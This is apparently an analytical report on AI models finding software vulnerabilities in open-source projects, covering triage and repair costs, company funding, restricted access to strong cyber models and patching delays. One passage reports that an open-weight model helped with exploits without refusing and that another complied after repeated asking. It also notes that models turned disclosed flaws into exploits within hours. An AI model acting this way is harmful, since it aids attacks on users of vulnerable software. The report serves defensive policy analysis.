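A simple calculation shows when a supplied patch saves time. Let w be the time a maintainer needs to write a fix, r the time needed to check a supplied one, and p the chance that the supplied one is correct. With the patch, the maintainer spends on average

$r + (1 - p)\,w$

because a bad patch means writing the fix anyway. The patch saves time only if r is less than p × w. Suppose that writing takes three hours and checking takes one. At Claude Code's 62%, the average falls from three hours to about 2.1. With perfect patches it falls to one hour, and it can't go lower unless the maintainer stops checking.

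In this example, perfect patches would triple the rate of fixes from 3.2 a day to about 10, assuming that maintainers' hours are the only limit and that they currently write every fix themselves. Anthropic was sending 21 reports a day. Maintainers would still fall behind if most of those reports needed a fix, but they could catch up if most projects were like curl, where only one report in nine was a vulnerability and the ordinary bugs could wait.

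### What better models could speed up

Better models would probably help most by shortening the queue of unchecked candidates. A model can learn to be good at reproducing crashes, spotting duplicate reports and reading a project's own severity rules. The firms already reject few findings, so the useful improvements would be fewer duplicates and more realistic severity ratings. KIberblick's results suggest that maintainers act on reports when somebody has done these checks first.

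For now, Anthropic has dealt with its shortage of reviewers partly by sending reports to open-source maintainers sooner and leaving them to do the sorting. In *Launching an opt-in vulnerability-finding service for open-source software* (2026), the company says it had reviewed only about 6,000 of more than 29,000 candidate vulnerabilities, and it presents OSS Scanner as a way for projects to get results sooner.

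Better models also add to maintainers' work by finding flaws that earlier models missed. Whether maintainers catch up depends on how many flaws remain in the code and how quickly programmers add new ones. A project like curl, with an active team, may be starting to run out of serious flaws, while the first thorough scan of a neglected library may find more than its maintainers can handle in a year.

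Some maintainers will probably let models review patches once the models have a good record. The time for checking a patch would then fall towards zero, as a believer in the byproduct view could point out. But maintainers' trust will probably take longer to develop than the models do, because a maintainer who accepts a bad patch has to answer to everyone who uses the software, and the failures in the Zhang study were of the kind that automatic tests miss. Projects where nobody has time to set up model review will be the last to adopt it.

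Better models alone would remove much of the delay before a flaw is reported and part of the delay afterwards. They would do little for a project whose only maintainer doesn't answer email. Somebody has to give that maintainer time or take over the work, which usually means paying for it. Anthropic's free scanner isn't meant for such projects, since Anthropic's *OSS Scanner* (2026) describes it as a service for teams that can already keep up with verified reports of serious flaws.

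## Who pays to scan and repair open-source software

AI companies pay for much of the computing used to scan open-source software for flaws with AI. Checking the results and repairing the code mostly takes human time, much of it from maintainers who are not paid for this work. Large firms can buy repairs for the old versions they run, while other users wait for a volunteer or a distribution to provide them.

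### The parts of the bill

| Part | What the work involves | Who pays for it now |
|---|---|---|
| Model compute | Running a model over the code, usually many times | AI companies, through free scans and credits; firms that scan code on their own account |
| Triage | Checking that a report is real, new and serious | Anthropic, for reports that go through its six outside firms; otherwise mostly the maintainers |
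| Patch writing | Writing a fix and testing it | Maintainers, with some help from models and from engineers whom companies pay |
| Maintainer review | Deciding whether the fix goes into the project | Maintainers, or their employers |
| Backporting | Adapting the fix to older versions | Distributions' packagers, and customers of companies such as Red Hat |

Maintainer review is the hardest part to delegate, because only a maintainer can accept a change. Greg Kroah-Hartman, a Linux maintainer, said in IT Brew's *Linux Foundation gets funding boost from Big Tech* (2026) that the core Linux team can handle its reports. He was more worried about the 500 most used open-source projects, which usually have one to five developers each. Google's *This Week in Open Source for November 13, 2026* (2026) links to a talk about one of these small teams, the two maintainers of Ingress NGINX. The software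 directs incoming traffic for about half of all Kubernetes clusters (groups of machines that run software together).

Companies have begun to pay for more of the triage. According to Wolf and Cochran (2026), in *Maintainers don't need more AI bug reports. They need fixes*, GitHub and Microsoft ran a pilot that reduced thousands of raw AI findings to 99 checked, private reports for six projects, about 16 each.

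The EU's Cyber Resilience Act adds to the work. Since 11 September 2026 it has required "stewards", the organisations that support open-source projects, to report flaws that attackers are using. Stewards are exempt from penalties, as TNW's *Anthropic will give defenders what its strongest model finds* (2026) notes, but reporting still takes time.

### OSS-Fuzz, an earlier free scanner

Good fuzzing programs were free before Google launched OSS-Fuzz in 2016, but few volunteers could run them properly. A fuzzer needs machines that run continuously and a fuzz target, which is a small piece of test code that passes the fuzzer's inputs to one part of the program. Someone who understands the project has to write that code and keep it working as the project changes.

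Google provided free machines for OSS-Fuzz and paid people to connect projects to it. By 2025, Google credited the service with helping to find and fix more than 13,000 vulnerabilities and 50,000 other bugs in about 1,000 projects. Nobody knows how many of these flaws other people would have found, but free fuzzing programs were already available to all those projects.

The test code, or target, remained a weak point because a fuzzer can only examine the code that a target reaches. Google's Big Sleep agent found its SQLite flaw partly because earlier fuzzing set-ups had left out the faulty component. To reach more code, Google began using language models to write targets. In November 2024 it reported that targets written or improved by AI had led to 26 new vulnerabilities, including one in the encryption library OpenSSL that had probably been there for two decades.

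A free tool achieved much less without a sponsor than with one, which gives some support to dedicated funding. But general models have since greatly reduced one of the sponsor's expenses, the labour of connecting projects, which gives some support to relying on them instead.

OSS-Fuzz's reports were also easier to confirm than some reports from AI scanners. A fuzzer's report includes the input that made the program crash, so a maintainer can confirm the problem by running the program on it. Some flaws that AI models report cause no crash, so maintainers cannot confirm them this way.

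### The money of 2026

In March 2026 the Linux Foundation (2026), a non-profit that supports Linux and many other projects, announced $12.5 million in grants from Anthropic, Amazon Web Services (AWS), GitHub, Google, Google DeepMind, Microsoft and OpenAI. Two of the foundation's security programmes, Alpha-Omega and the Open Source Security Foundation (OpenSSF), manage the money. Alpha-Omega had previously made over 70 grants worth more than $20 million, averaging a little under $300,000 each.

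Grants like these can pay people, but the donors also want to fund other things. AWS expects Alpha-Omega to provide tools, automation and training. In *Our latest investment in open source security for the AI era* (Kotsovinos and Flynn, 2026), two Google executives say they want to move from finding flaws to "actually deploying fixes". If Alpha-Omega and OpenSSF divided the $12.5 million equally among the 500 projects that worry Kroah-Hartman, each would get $25,000, enough for a few months of one engineer's time. Kroah-Hartman warned in the foundation's announcement that grants alone wouldn't solve the problem, and said OpenSSF could help maintainers process reports.

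Project Glasswing followed in April with up to $100 million in credits for using Anthropic's model, $2.5 million in donations to Alpha-Omega and OpenSSF, and $1.5 million to the Apache Software Foundation, which hosts many widely used projects (Zemlin, 2026, *Introducing Project Glasswing*). The credits were worth up to 25 times as much as the cash, but they also cover work by partners such as Apple and JPMorgan Chase, so only some of them pay for scanning open-source code.

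Anthropic's $2.5 million April donation may already be counted in the $12.5 million March grant. AWS gave $2.5 million of that grant, which would fit equal shares from Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft (which owns GitHub) and OpenAI. If the April donation was Anthropic's share, the two announcements total $14 million in cash, not $16.5 million.

In August Anthropic announced a $35 million Defender Advantage Fund, made up entirely of Claude credits. According to Anthropic's *Bringing the cybersecurity capabilities of Claude Mythos 5 to more defenders* (2026), the credits go to organisations that help maintainers. Recipients can patch flaws in widely used projects, automate scanning and patching in ways that others can copy, or try designs that resist whole classes of attack. Anthropic is starting with a few large pilot grants.

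OpenAI made the largest promise in *Daybreak for Frontline Defenders* (OpenAI, 2026), committing $1 billion to subsidised access to its security products, training, technical support and partnerships. Open-source projects share this with water utilities, electricity grids, local governments, smaller banks and charities. Help Net Security reports in *OpenAI is putting $1 billion behind Daybreak for defenders* that the billion is credit for OpenAI's own products, and that the company wants recipients to use it within six months. OpenAI also lists $17 million in credits and direct support specifically for open source.

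| Commitment in 2026 | Credits, access or services | Cash that can pay people |
|---|---|---|
| Joint grant, March | none | $12.5 million |
| Project Glasswing, April | up to $100 million | $4 million, possibly including $2.5 million from the March grant |
| Defender Advantage Fund, August | $35 million | none |
| OpenAI's frontline programme, September | $1 billion, for many kinds of organisation | no separate figure |

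GitHub's Secure Open Source Fund gives projects both cash and credits for Azure, Microsoft's cloud computing service. *Investing in the people shaping open source and securing the future together* announces another $5.5 million in "Azure credits and funding" for it. Each project in the spring session was to receive $10,000 in cash, along with $100,000 in Azure credits and three weeks of security training. GitHub found that security improves most when it ties the money to specific results.

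TNW objected that "credits are not maintainers." It argued that a fund that pays in model credits helps projects that already have people to run the model. Credits don't give volunteer maintainers more time.

Credits still have some value for repair, because an organisation with paid engineers can use them to spend less cash on computing and to have a model write part of the patch. Zemlin, who runs the Linux Foundation, reports that Kroah-Hartman was at first sceptical of AI-written patches but later called some of them "pretty good". If a company charges more for a model than it costs to run, each credit costs the company less than its face value. A promise of "up to" $100 million in credits may cost the company much less than that, and unused credits cost it nothing.

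### Free scans and the work of sorting them

Anthropic modelled its OSS Scanner, launched in October, on OSS-Fuzz. Maintainers apply through a public code repository and supply a project description file and an isolated test environment without internet access, according to Infobae's *Anthropic ofrece escaneos gratis de seguridad con IA para proyectos de software* (2026). They had submitted 116 applications by the time of the announcement. Infobae also reports that the Defender Advantage Fund keeps the scans free. If so, the scanner uses some of the $35 million rather than adding to it.

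Maintainers triage the reports themselves. In return, they can set which inputs the scanner treats as untrusted and how it rates severity, and an unchecked report does not start a 90-day countdown to publication. They can also pause the reports or leave.

In Axios' *AI agents spam the volunteers securing open-source software*, Christopher Robinson, OpenSSF's chief technology officer, described a maintainer spending two to eight unbudgeted hours on a report. His figures were illustrative, and he was talking about a flood of reports that included many bad ones. By 2 November, Anthropic had sent maintainers 3,225 reports without an outside check. At Robinson's rates, sorting them would take about 6,500 to 26,000 hours, or 4 to 16 people working full time for a year. The lower figure is probably closer, because Anthropic's reports are usually accurate and explain how to reproduce the flaw.

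The Apache Software Foundation used its own staff as intermediaries between the scanner and the volunteers. Its *Security scanning at Foundation scale*, published in August, described scans of 230 code repositories in three days, using Claude Mythos 5 on capacity donated by Anthropic. Before the scans, 75 of the foundation's project committees worked through a threat model, which describes what their software must protect, what it trusts and which risks they have already accepted. Apache's security team reviewed each threat model.

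Scans that used a reviewed threat model cost about a fifth less, because the AI model did not have to rediscover deliberate design decisions. The maintainers also received fewer irrelevant findings. Each finding came with a separately reviewed draft patch, and Apache ordered the reports by practical importance instead of severity alone. The committees still have to assess the findings and make the repairs, and Apache has not said how many repairs they have completed.

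Volunteers' work on threat models is not counted in Anthropic's donation, but it made the donated computing more useful. Apache could organise that work because it has its own security and tooling teams. A project that belongs to no foundation would have to do all of it alone.

### Lightwell, the commercial route

IBM and its subsidiary Red Hat sell repairs to open-source software through Lightwell, which they announced with a $5 billion investment and more than 20,000 engineers (ITPro, *IBM and Red Hat report hundreds of open source fixes*). Business customers name the open-source components they depend on and ask for priority review. Engineers then use AI to look for flaws and develop fixes, and people test each fix before customers receive it.

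The firms say they have fixed more than 400 previously unknown flaws in widely used Java libraries. They also backport the fixes to the versions customers run and deliver them through software channels that work with customers' existing systems. By July the service offered over 6,500 patched components for Java, Python and other languages. All these figures come from the companies, and 400 fixes so far is few for the sums they announced.

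Lightwell pays for all the human labour except the project's own review. A bank that runs a ten-year-old component can get a repaired copy of that version instead of replacing the component. The business model makes sense because Red Hat has sold backported fixes for over two decades. Supporters of the byproduct view can fairly point out that no donor had to pay for Lightwell.

Some of the benefit reaches people who don't pay. IBM and Red Hat offer their fixes to the original projects, and in August they gave universities, non-governmental organisations and think tanks free access. But they keep the details secret for a time to protect participants, so participants may have the repair before other users know about the flaw. A small business, a volunteer-run distribution or the owner of a home router has to wait for the project to accept and release the fix. Users of old versions may then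 need a backport, which the project may not provide.

Customers' requests also influence which software gets attention. Java libraries are common in large companies, so many firms will ask for them. A library that mostly runs in cheap household devices may have as many users but no customer willing to pay for priority. Lightwell may also send more patches to small teams, who then have to review them.

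### A budget for 5,000 reports

Anthropic had sent maintainers 5,087 reports by November, so 5,000 is a realistic size for a worked example. Robinson's range provides the triage time. The other inputs below are assumptions, chosen to be easy to change:

- The computing costs $500 for each report.
- Triage takes five hours, the middle of Robinson's range.
- 70% of reports need a fix. This lies between Patch the Planet, where Trail of Bits lists a fix for one-third of the reports so far, and curl, where 41 of 45 scanner reports identified something to fix.
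- A fix takes eight hours to write and test, and three hours to review.
- Half of the fixes need backporting, which takes eight hours each.
- Every hour costs $100, including hours that volunteers give for nothing.

With N reports, the total cost is

$C = N\,[\,c + w t + q w (p + r + b)\,]$

Here c is the computing cost per report, w the hourly cost, t the triage hours, and q the share of reports that need a fix. The last bracket contains the hours per fix for writing (p), review (r) and backporting (b). Only half the fixes need backporting, so b averages four hours.

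| Part | Hours | Cost |
|---|---|---|
| Model compute | – | $2.50 million |
| Triage | 25,000 | $2.50 million |
| Patch writing | 28,000 | $2.80 million |
| Maintainer review | 10,500 | $1.05 million |
| Backporting | 14,000 | $1.40 million |
| **Total** | **77,500** | **$10.25 million** |

The last three parts, which make up repair, cost $5.25 million, about half the total. Human work accounts for three-quarters of the total and would occupy about 48 people for a year, at 1,600 hours each. Free computing would lower the total by $2.5 million but would not reduce the human work.

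| What halves | New total | Fall |
|---|---|---|
| Computing cost | $9.0 million | 12% |
| Triage hours | $9.0 million | 12% |
| Repair hours | $7.6 million | 26% |
| Triage and repair hours | $6.4 million | 38% |

Halving the repair hours has the largest effect of any single change, but repair would still cost slightly more than either computing or triage.

The computing cost is the least certain figure in this budget. DARPA's AI Cyber Challenge cost $152 per successful task, while Anthropic spent almost $20,000 on the Mythos Preview runs that led to one flaw. If every report cost $20,000, computing would come to $100 million, far more than everything else in the budget. But a search of that size should find more than one flaw, and if it found 30, each would cost about $670. Computing would cost more than repair if it exceeded $1,050 per report, roughly twice the assumed price.

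Better models and falling prices should reduce most of these costs. The reports Apache receives already include a patch, so its committees may need much less than eight hours to produce a fix. Time spent on review will probably fall more slowly.

The human work in this budget costs $1,550 per report. At that rate, the $14 million to $16.5 million in cash from the March grant and Glasswing would pay for about 9,000 to 10,600 reports if the recipients spent all of it on labour, but it also has to pay for tools and training. Anthropic alone has listed almost 38,000 candidates, and other companies are scanning too. Not every candidate will become a report, but the cash is small compared with the possible work.

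### Whether the companies' money supports the byproduct view

This money fits the definition of dedicated funding because sales of general models don't require it, so it counts against the byproduct view. Zemlin argues that maintainers must get these tools free, because removing the cost is "the only way" to achieve wide adoption. If he is right, many maintainers would go without the tools at the market price.

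Someone who holds the byproduct view could answer that the companies acted within months of their models becoming good at finding flaws, without anyone having to persuade a government or charity to pay. Their motive was not necessarily altruism, since Google and Anthropic both rely heavily on open-source code, as Engadget's *Anthropic now offers a free vulnerability-finding service for open-source software* points out. Credits also introduce developers to a product they may later buy. On this view, free scanning is a predictable cost of selling AI models, like a free trial.

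If a foundation bought model time to scan a famous library, it would probably be spending money that an AI company would otherwise have provided. AI companies seem much less likely to fund the labour. Most of what they have promised can be spent only on their own products, and they have promised much less in cash. Review time and backports for old systems do little to sell a model, so the companies have less reason to fund them.

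The companies have also promised little about how long the support will last. In February and March, Anthropic and OpenAI offered maintainers free subscriptions worth $200 a month, but for only six months (Willison, 2026, *Codex for Open Source*). OpenAI's billion also has a six-month target, and OpenAI's *Apply for Daybreak access credits* warns applicants that the company guarantees neither funding nor access. These terms are sensible for a new programme, but they are too short and uncertain for a maintainer to hire anyone.

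OSS-Fuzz, which Google has run for ten years, is the best reason for optimism. It has probably lasted because it is useful to Google as well as to the projects, and because Google can easily run it on the many machines it owns. Free AI scanning has the same advantages and may last as long. Payments that create work for the company's own staff look less likely to last. ITPro reports that Google has paused its bounty scheme for flaws in open-source software after a sharp rise in automated submissions, which were mostly invalid.

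Public funders can fill the gap without building a rival scanner. The Atlantic Council, an American think tank, recommends building on organisations that already do this work, including the Linux Foundation, GitHub's fund and OSS-Fuzz. It also wants AI companies to publish data on their security experiments with open-source projects. Based on the figures above, public funders would help most by paying for more hours of triage, review and backporting, especially in projects with no foundation behind them and no customers to buy the repairs.

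## Whether defenders are protected before attackers catch up

Paying for triage, review and backporting helps most if repairs reach users before attackers can exploit the flaws. General models give attackers and defenders the same skills, and Anthropic warned in May 2026 that models like Mythos Preview greatly reduce the time and money an attack takes. Even a free defence could therefore come too late to protect anyone.

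Attackers can find a flaw themselves, with a model as good as the defenders', or wait for the fix and compare the new code with the old. The second method has become cheap for anyone with a strong model. In June Anthropic's security team reported that Mythos Preview had turned recently disclosed flaws in Firefox and the Windows kernel into working exploits within hours, for about $2,000 each, according to the Atlantic Council's *New AI models are pushing open-source security to its limits* (2026).

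Count the days from the moment a defender finds a flaw. The maintainers release a fix on day f, and a user takes another i days to install it. Attackers get an equally good model on day L, and once the fix is public they need e days to build an exploit. The user is sure to be safe only if

$f + i < \min(L,\; f + e)$

This test is cautious because it assumes that attackers find the flaw as soon as their model is good enough and start studying the fix as soon as it appears. Companies that restrict access to their strongest models are trying to increase L. The restriction may also keep e larger, since attackers have to write exploits with a weaker model.

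### The organisations that got the models first

Anthropic itself chose the members of Project Glasswing. The first group of about 50, in April 2026, included Apple, Amazon, Broadcom, CrowdStrike, Microsoft and NVIDIA, according to Engadget's *Anthropic expands its Claude Mythos preview to more partners*. The 150 or so that followed in June came from more than 15 countries, and many worked in power, water, healthcare or communications. Anthropic looked for organisations where a successful attack could be catastrophic. It estimated that, for most of them, a major attack could affect more than 100 million people.

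Many of the June members were vendors, so their customers benefit too if they install the repaired versions. But Anthropic wrote that hundreds of thousands of organisations, researchers and maintainers would probably need the most advanced cyber tools. The 200 members were at most 0.1% of that number.

European institutions complained most loudly about being left out. Schaefer's *Anthropic shuts the EU out of its most advanced cyber AI model* (2026) described European banks, software companies and governments that could not test their defences against Mythos Preview, while a mainly American group of companies could. The Next Web reported that Germany's central bank called on the EU to demand access. The EU's cybersecurity agency, ENISA, got a place in the group with access around the start of June, according to unnamed sources in Bloomberg's *Anthropic to Give Mythos to First EU Body Ahead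 of Wider Release* (2026).

Even defenders in the programme could lose access. In June the American government applied export controls to Anthropic's newer model, Claude Fable 5, and Anthropic shut off its customers' access. CEPS (2026), a Brussels think tank, noted that Europe had no say in this decision and that ENISA had already spent weeks petitioning a private company for access.

OpenAI's Daybreak programme gives approved defenders access to GPT-5.5 through the Trusted Access for Cyber scheme. In the month or so before 22 June, OpenAI set up partnerships under the scheme with Australia, Canada, France, Germany, Japan, South Korea and EU institutions including ENISA. OpenAI decides who qualifies, so these defenders also depend on a company's judgement. But governments outside the United States got access sooner than they had from Anthropic.

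Access has widened since. In September Anthropic released one model in two versions (Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Mythos 5.1* (2026)). Fable 5.1 is available to everyone, and Mythos 5.1, whose safeguards allow more security work, is available to approved users. On 30 November Anthropic made Mythos 5.2 available to verified American public-sector security teams through AWS GovCloud, Amazon's cloud service for government work (Anthropic's *Verified U.S. public sector cyber defenders can now find and fix hidden* (2026)). Some agencies had tried Mythos Preview in the spring, but teams that could only use GovCloud had waited almost eight months for access.

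### How long the head start lasts

Restricting access to a model stops helping once anyone can download an equally good one. AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*, published in July 2026, found that the best open-weight models matched the cyber skills of closed models released 4 to 7 months earlier. The delay had been 6 to 10 months for open-weight models released between January and September 2025.

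The lower figure comes from 70 short tasks, such as finding a flaw or taking apart an unfamiliar program. GLM-5.2, a Chinese open-weight model released in June 2026, did about as well on these as Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.3-Codex, which are both four months older. The higher figure comes from simulated attacks on whole networks, where GLM-5.2 got only as far as Claude Opus 4.5, which is almost seven months older. AISI estimates that one of these attacks, which has 32 steps, would take a human expert about 20 hours.

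AISI treats the network result as weaker evidence because it has few such simulations. The simulations also lack active defenders, so they are easier than attacks on well-protected organisations. When a model stalls, AISI can't tell whether the model lacks hacking skill or the ability to keep a long plan going. AISI made no special effort to get the best performance from the open models, so the true delay may be slightly shorter.

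The most important limit of the July comparison is that it covers only older closed models. It leaves out Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5, which in April made some of the largest jumps in cyber skill that AISI had ever seen. AISI says its result doesn't predict whether open models will repeat those jumps as quickly. If the delay found for the older models also applied to Mythos Preview, an open model would have matched it between early August and early November 2026. The organisations that joined Glasswing in June would then have had two to five months to use their advantage.

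A later test by AISI and its American counterpart found that Kimi K3, a Chinese open-weight model, beat GLM-5.2 but was far behind the leading American models at writing exploits, according to The Decoder's *Kimi K3 trails frontier US models by a wide margin*. The early end of the range therefore looks less likely. In June, Anthropic expected many other companies to have such models within 6 to 12 months, which would give defenders more time.

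When open models catch up, attackers will find them convenient. Kimi K3 helped with exploits and attacks without refusing. DeepSeek V4-Pro, another Chinese model, sometimes refused AISI's tasks but complied when asked again a few times. A long simulated attack cost about $85 with either of the two Claude models, compared with an estimated $46 with GLM-5.2 and $1.19 with DeepSeek V4-Pro.

### How long organisations take to install fixes

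Most organisations benefit from the head start only by installing updates. The best figures on how fast they do so come from the annual breach report of Verizon, an American telecoms company. The report relies partly on CISA's Known Exploited Vulnerabilities catalogue, which lists the flaws that organisations have most reason to fix because attackers have already used them.

The table combines Verizon's results, from Help Net Security's *Verizon DBIR* (2026), with Qualys's results, from Abbasi's *Inside the 2026 Verizon DBIR* (2026). Qualys is a security company that supplied more than a billion records for Verizon's report. An instance is one flaw on one system.

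| Flaws in CISA's catalogue | Year before | Latest year |
|---|---|---|
| Flaws that organisations fully fixed | 38% | 26% |
| Median time to a full fix | 32 days | 43 days |
| Instances still open 28 days after CISA listed the flaw | 27% | 35% |
| Instances patched before CISA listed the flaw | 16.6% | 12.1% |
| Total instances | 296 million | 527 million |

Security teams closed more instances than in any earlier year, and the median time from detection to closure stayed at nine days, but the number of instances grew faster than the number closed. Verizon's data end in October 2025, before the surge in AI-discovered flaws, so the load has probably grown since. By May 2026 one release from the security vendor Palo Alto Networks contained over five times as many patches as usual. Jim Sherlock of the security firm ProCircular told Help Net Security that companies should look at their patch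 cycles, because warnings would arrive faster than their maintenance schedules could handle.

Abbasi concludes that gradually adding staff or tools will not close the gap, and that organisations need automated repair. Qualys sells products for managing such repairs, so it has an interest in that conclusion. In its own data, a minority of organisations do much better than the rest by patching the flaws most likely to attract attackers before CISA lists them. Some of the delay therefore comes from how organisations set priorities, which they can change without better AI.

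Average repair times can understate how long repairs take, because they leave out unfinished repairs. Verizon's figure of 43 days seems to cover only the flaws that organisations finished fixing, since organisations never fully fixed about three-quarters of their flaws. Anthropic's two-week average for patching serious flaws also leaves out the unpatched ones. Anthropic had been scanning for only a few months, so slow repairs had little time to enter the average. The two weeks also end when the project has a patch, before any user has installed it.

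Governments can set deadlines for fixing flaws. In June CISA (2026) ordered American federal agencies to fix high-risk flaws quickly and let them postpone the rest. The limits run from 3 to 60 days, according to Inside Privacy's *CISA Releases Binding Operational Directive on Prioritizing Security Updates Based on Risk*. The three-day limit applies when attackers are already using a flaw on an exposed system, can automate the attack and would gain full control. Agencies have 180 days to comply, until early December, according to Smith's (2026) *CISA Orders Federal Civilian Agencies to Prioritize Vulnerability Patching by Risk*. The order covers only civilian federal agencies, so it does not bind private hospitals, for example.

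Some systems are never patched. Qualys puts 9% of instances, about 47 million, in a group with no prospect of repair in the near future. Routers and other devices that connect a network to the internet are a particular problem because owners keep using them after manufacturers stop issuing updates. Garrity told the podcast Open Source Security that VulnCheck's list of exploited flaws often includes flaws in these devices, which CISA's catalogue tends to leave out. CISA issued a separate directive on unsupported devices in the first half of 2026. A better model could perhaps write a patch for an old router, but without a manufacturer to distribute it, the owner usually has to replace the router.

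### The wolfSSL flaw against the clock

The wolfSSL flaw, which let an attacker forge a website's certificate, shows how these delays add up. The table lists the flaw's known dates alongside estimates of 43 days for installation (Verizon's median) and 4 to 7 months for open models to catch up with Mythos Preview (AISI).

| Date in 2026 | Days since discovery | Event |
|---|---|---|
| 26 March | 0 | Mythos Preview finds the flaw and Anthropic reports it |
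| 8 April | 13 | wolfSSL releases the fix, so attackers can study it |
| 21 May | 56 | An organisation that uses wolfSSL's own release finishes installing it (estimate) |
| 2 June | 68 | Anthropic publishes the technical details |
| 13 July | 109 | Debian 12 receives its fix |
| Early August | about 130 | Open models match Mythos Preview, at the earliest (estimate) |
| 7 August | 134 | Debian 13 is still vulnerable |
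| 25 August | 152 | An organisation that uses Debian 12 finishes installing the fix (estimate) |
| Early November | about 225 | Open models match Mythos Preview, at the latest (estimate) |

An organisation that took the fix straight from wolfSSL was safe well before attackers could have had a similar model. One that relied on Debian 12 and installed the update at Verizon's median speed would have finished 22 days after the early estimate of when attackers could have had such a model, and more than two months before the late estimate. Installation could have been quicker, since many servers install security updates automatically. It could also have been slower, because Verizon's median covers flaws that attackers were already using, which organisations treat as urgent.

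However, the time open models take to catch up matters less once a fix is public, because attackers can read the repaired code. Debian 12's users waited more than three months for the patched package while that code was public. If an attacker could have built an exploit in that time, the head start would not have protected those users. Attackers may have found this too difficult, or had easier targets. Public models were still poor at writing exploits in the spring, as Opus 4.6's attempts on Firefox showed, though forging a certificate takes different skills from attacking a browser.

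The table's last row doesn't apply to smart-home sensors or routers that use wolfSSL, and many owners probably never install the new firmware.

### What attackers have done so far

In the first half of 2026, the number of exploited flaws rose more slowly than the number of published ones. If AI had already given attackers the advantage, the two should have risen together. *VulnCheck State of Exploitation 1H-2026* (Garrity, 2026) reports 495 flaws with first evidence of exploitation, 10% more than in the previous six months, while the number of new CVE records rose by 45%. Attackers exploited about 200 flaws within 31 days of publication, much as in the two previous years.

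Garrity also looked at 1,061 flaws found with AI's help. Attackers had used 14 of them, or 1.3%, about the same rate as for all flaws. Of 126 published CVE records that he traced to Anthropic's findings, one described a flaw that attackers had used. He concluded that the danger was real but modest, and that giving defenders better models would probably help them more than it helped attackers. These figures are good evidence that flaws found with AI are not especially dangerous once they are published. They can't show how often attackers themselves find flaws with AI, because a criminal who does so has no reason to report the flaw or credit the model.

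The median time between a flaw's publication and the first evidence of an attack fell to 80 days, from 120 in 2025. Garrity told Open Source Security that attackers are probably moving faster, but that better detection could also explain the change. He also suggested that a limited number of people carry out attacks, and that they return to products they already know. If so, a large increase in new flaws in obscure software may do less harm than one would expect from the totals.

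Damage can grow even when the number of exploited flaws holds steady, because VulnCheck's list counts a flaw once whether a spy agency used it on a single target or criminals used it on hundreds of thousands of machines. Verizon found that, even before the surge in flaws discovered by AI, exploiting flaws had overtaken stolen passwords as the most common way into a network for the first time in its report's 19 years.

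Other companies' figures disagree with VulnCheck's, partly because each keeps its own list. Flashpoint's *Global Threat Intelligence Report* counted 239 exploited flaws in the same half-year, compared with 82 in CISA's catalogue. Rapid7 (2026), which sells security services, reported that newly exploited flaws had risen from 8% to 40% in the second quarter, and took this as a sign that attackers were outpacing normal patching. Trends within one list are more reliable than comparisons between lists, but attacks appear on even the best list only after somebody notices them.

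VulnCheck's figures also stop in June. Only approved users had Mythos Preview until then, and GLM-5.2 came out that month. Few attackers can have had a model that strong, so we should expect a steady count whether the head start was working or the danger was overstated all along. Data from 2027 will be a better test, because open models may have caught up by then.

Even at a steady rate, attackers are faster than many organisations. They exploited nearly a quarter of the 495 flaws, about 116, on or before the day of publication. Installing updates faster would have made little difference for those flaws, and only finding them earlier or blocking the attacks another way would have helped.

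### Shielding a system before the patch

Shirudo, which OpenAI and Cisco released on 23 November 2026, is meant to protect Linux systems while their owners prepare a patch. Each protection, called a shield, is a small program that blocks the one action an attack depends on. OpenAI says that blocking an operation completely could take a service offline, because normal requests may use it too.

Shields run through eBPF, a Linux feature that lets small, checked programs run at set points inside the operating system. A security team first watches how a proposed shield would affect normal traffic. If the team approves the shield, someone signs it cryptographically, and the system checks the signature before loading it. The service keeps running throughout. A security chip called a Trusted Platform Module (TPM) helps record which shields the team has loaded or removed.

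In the companies' main test, OpenAI's Codex wrote a shield against Java4Shell, a flaw in the Java programming language's software. The shield added a check to the part of Java that decodes a common text format. When the team attached the shield to a running copy of Elasticsearch, a search program, it blocked the attack and Elasticsearch kept working. This was a single test that the tool's own builders designed and ran.

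Infosecurity Magazine's *OpenAI and Cisco Release Open-Source Tool to Shield Unpatched Linux Systems* reports that Shirudo is still a pre-release version, and that real use requires a recent TPM chip and a Linux kernel with Shirudo's own changes. It also reports that John Fastabend, an engineer at Isovalent, the Cisco company behind much of the work, said at a Linux meeting that his team often came across flaws with no suitable place in the kernel to attach a shield. According to Cruzado's *Cisco and OpenAI Launch Shirudo for Linux Runtime Security*, Shirudo also stops some popular tools from working on the same machine, including the networking software Cilium and the security monitor Falco.

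Both sides can cite Shirudo. A general model wrote the shield, and the tool is free to use. But the shield needs a dedicated system to run on, which engineers built by rewriting Tetragon, an open-source security tool Isovalent released in 2022. Cisco already uses Tetragon to protect its own products, so it had a commercial reason to pay for much of that work.

OpenAI hopes to eventually release tested shields alongside the details of a flaw. That could cut a user's exposure from weeks to hours, though a published shield, like a published patch, would also show attackers where to look. Teams with expert Linux staff will probably benefit first. A hospital that struggles to install ordinary updates is unlikely to maintain a modified kernel, so shields will reach it only if a supplier builds them into a product it already buys.

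## What general and biological models can do in pathogen analysis

In an outbreak, analysts first have to find out what is making people ill, whether it is new and how far it will spread, whereas defenders usually know what to fix once someone reports a software flaw. General models already do some of this analysis well. Early warning depends on noticing organisms that nobody asked the models to look for, and they are much less reliable at that.

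Biological foundation models, which learn from biological sequences instead of text, are the main alternative to general models. The table divides defensive analysis into six tasks and gives a rough assessment of each.

| Task | What the analyst wants to know | Does it look like a byproduct of general progress? |
|---|---|---|
| Reading outbreak reports | What is spreading, where, and how many people are ill? | Mostly |
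| Identifying a known organism | Which catalogued organisms are in this sample? | Partly, because the models still need existing tools and databases |
| Flagging an unfamiliar or altered sequence | Is anything here new, out of place or engineered? | Not yet |
| Forecasting spread | How many cases will the next weeks bring? | Partly, after extra training |
| Predicting escape from immunity | Will vaccines and past infections still protect people? | Unclear |
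| Helping to design vaccines and treatments | Which molecules are worth testing? | Largely, for the design work alone |

High scores on biology exams don't establish how well a model can analyse pathogens. AI developers often report results on the Virology Capabilities Test, which asks about laboratory methods and how to work out why an experiment has gone wrong. Experts got only 21.1% of its text-only questions right, according to *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026), but a model could do well on the test and still misread a wastewater sample.

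### Reading outbreak reports

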